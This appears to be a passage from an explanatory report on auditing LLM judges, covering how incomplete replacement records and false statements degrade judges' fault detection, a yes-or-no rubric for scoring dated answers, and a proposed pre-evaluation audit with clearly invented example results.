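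With a correct record, the judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults. A simple program that looks up each citation in the record would catch all 48, so this result reveals little about the judges.

### When the record has gaps

The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record at random. For a deleted replacement, the record listed the old document as "in force". The table shows how many of the 24 affected faults each judge caught. The judges had the texts of both documents in every column.

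| Judge | No record | Record lists "in force" | Record lists "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled as unverified | Warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. Gemini caught 43 of the 48 faults from the texts alone but only 25 with the record, one more than a lookup program would catch. A second random deletion, which shared half its items with the first, gave similar results.

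With the true wording "no replacement recorded", judges still caught far fewer faults than they did without a record, so they went wrong even without a false statement. They raised no objection at all for most of the faults they missed, so a tester reading the verdicts would see no sign of a problem.

The reason is unclear. Trusting an official-looking record is sensible when nothing in the prompt suggests that it has gaps. Gemini did often notice the conflict. When the researchers added "the record and the evidence disagree" to the list of possible reasons, Gemini chose it for 14 of the 24 faults, while the other three judges each chose it three times or fewer.

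### What a warning costs

When warned that the record omitted some replacements, three of the judges regained most of their lost catches, but false alarms also returned. On the 48 decoys, GPT-5.5 went from no false alarms to eight, Gemini from none to six, and Claude from four to seven. The higher counts are close to what the same judges produced with no record, so the judges seem to have gone back to relying on the texts rather than weighing them against the record.

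Whether the warning is worthwhile depends on how incomplete the record is. Suppose a judge checks 1,000 citations, of which 100 are to documents that a newer one replaced and 300 are to documents that a newer one updated but did not replace. The table applies GPT-5.5's rates to this example.

| Replacements missing from the record | Missed errors without warning | Missed errors with warning | Extra false alarms from the warning |
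|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 6 | 0 | 50 |
| 50 of 100 | 31 | 2 | 50 |

With ten gaps, each additional catch costs eight or nine false alarms. With 50 gaps, it costs fewer than two.

Another option is to keep the record out of the judge's prompt and have a program look up each citation in the record. The judge assesses the texts separately, and a person checks any citation on which the program and the judge disagree. Shah and colleagues did not test this, but their counts imply that the program and the judge together would flag 47 of the 48 faults if the judge were GPT-5.5 or Gemini, and 37 if it were Gemma. With the warning, Gemma caught 29. The false alarms would remain, but the person would know which citations to check.

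These results may not carry over to other subjects. A new RFC often repeats much of the old one's title and abstract, which makes a replacement easy to recognise. When the title had changed, GPT-5.5 caught 13 of 15 faults from the texts alone, while Claude caught 7 and Gemma caught 2. A new product or contract may look nothing like the one it replaces. Gaps in real records are also rarely random, and the newest changes are probably the most likely to be missing.

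### Yes-or-no questions and a computed score

Even with the right documents, a judge may give a well-written answer a high score despite a wrong date. Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Time Present and Time Past*, prevent this by not letting the judges choose the score. Their benchmark has 3,050 questions about Bangladesh's customs rules from 1969 to 2025. For the free-form answers, three judges from different companies each answer the same yes-or-no questions:

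- Does the answer give this reference date? (asked for each date)
- Does the answer contradict this reference date? (also asked for each date)
- Does the answer agree with the reference in meaning?

A program takes the majority reply to each question and computes the score.

| Dates in the reference | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1 if the meaning is right, otherwise 0 |
| One | 0 if the date is missing or wrong, 0.5 if only the date is right, 1 if the date and meaning are right |
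| Two or more | 0.5 × the share of dates that are right, plus 0.5 if every date and the meaning are right |

An answer that contradicts any reference date gets no credit for meaning. Suppose the question is when Apple announced the iPhone and when US sales began. An answer that gives only the announcement date, 9 January 2007, scores 0.25. One that gives both dates but swaps them scores at most 0.5.

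The tester can see which reply lowered a score and can change the weights without running the judges again. But an ambiguous question, such as one about the iPhone's "debut", can lower a score more under this rule, because an answer that gives the other existence date scores zero.

Strict date rules can also make a model look worse than it is. In one task, the question included a false statement about the law. Even with the correct documents in the prompt, no model got full marks on more than 27.6% of the items. The researchers conclude that models follow a confident false statement over the official text. That may be true, but a model that rejected the statement would also have missed full marks if it left out one of the reference dates.

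The three judges agreed closely with one another (Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several raters, was at least 0.83). Two experts gave the judges' decisions an average mark of 94.21 out of 100, which the paper reports as 94.21% agreement. The marks included reasoning and clarity, so the figure does not mean that 94% of the verdicts were right.

### An audit to run before the evaluation

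To audit a judge, a tester needs answers that dated records show to be true or false. The answers should come in pairs that differ in one fact, such as "Apple began selling the iPhone in the United States on 29 June 2007" and the same sentence with the date changed to 9 January 2007. The false version has to be plausible, or the judge can reject it without knowing the date.

The pairs should cover events before and after the judge's effective cutoff, with famous and obscure subjects in each period. The judge should see one answer at a time, in random order, with the same prompt and reasoning setting as in the real evaluation. If it can answer "can't tell", those verdicts should be reported separately.

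Here are invented results for 20 pairs in each group, from a judge that always gave a verdict.

| Group | Missed errors (false answers accepted, of 20) | False alarms (true answers rejected, of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff, famous | 1 | 1 |
| Before the cutoff, obscure | 8 | 3 |
| After the cutoff, famous | 3 | 9 |
| After the cutoff, obscure | 2 | 16 |

The judge was right on 117 of 160 answers (73%), but it made different mistakes on two groups. It accepted many plausible wrong dates for obscure things from before the cutoff, and it rejected almost every answer, true or false, about obscure things from after the cutoff. A tester who counted only missed errors would think the judge did well on the second group.

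In the next part of the audit, the judge grades the same answer at two dates. For example, "No" is the correct answer to "Could customers buy an iPhone in Apple's US stores?" on 1 March 2007 but wrong on 1 August 2007. The audit changes the date in the question and keeps the date in the system prompt fixed. The judge might grade 20 such answers, each at both dates.

| | Accepted at the later date (missed error) | Rejected at the later date (correct) |
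|---|---|---|
| Accepted at the earlier date (correct) | 2 | 6 |
| Rejected at the earlier date (false alarm) | 1 | 11 |

The judge caught 17 of the 20 outdated answers, but it also rejected 12 of the 20 at the date when they were right. It judged only six correctly at both dates.

The tester can then repeat the audit with each kind of help. For the 40 pairs from after the cutoff, the results might look like this:

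| What the judge receives | Missed errors (of 40) | False alarms (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 25 |
| Web search | 6 | 9 |
| Dated documents | 2 | 3 |
| Dated documents, half of them replaced with outdated versions | 11 | 13 |

The last row is a stress test. Here the judge works well with a good collection but depends heavily on it, so the tester should check the collection before paying for a better judge. The equivalent test for a record of replacements is to delete some entries and look only at the answers they affect.

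Groups of 20 are enough to find large problems, but not to rank similar judges. A false-alarm rate of 16 in 20 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 58% to 92%. The effect of these errors also depends on the mix of answers in the real evaluation. Without help, this judge would wrongly reject about 40 of 50 correct answers about obscure recent things, but that weakness doesn't matter if the evaluation contains no such answers.

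Testers should repeat the audit shortly before each evaluation, because a judge can change while its model name stays the same, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in the citation tests by Kim and colleagues.
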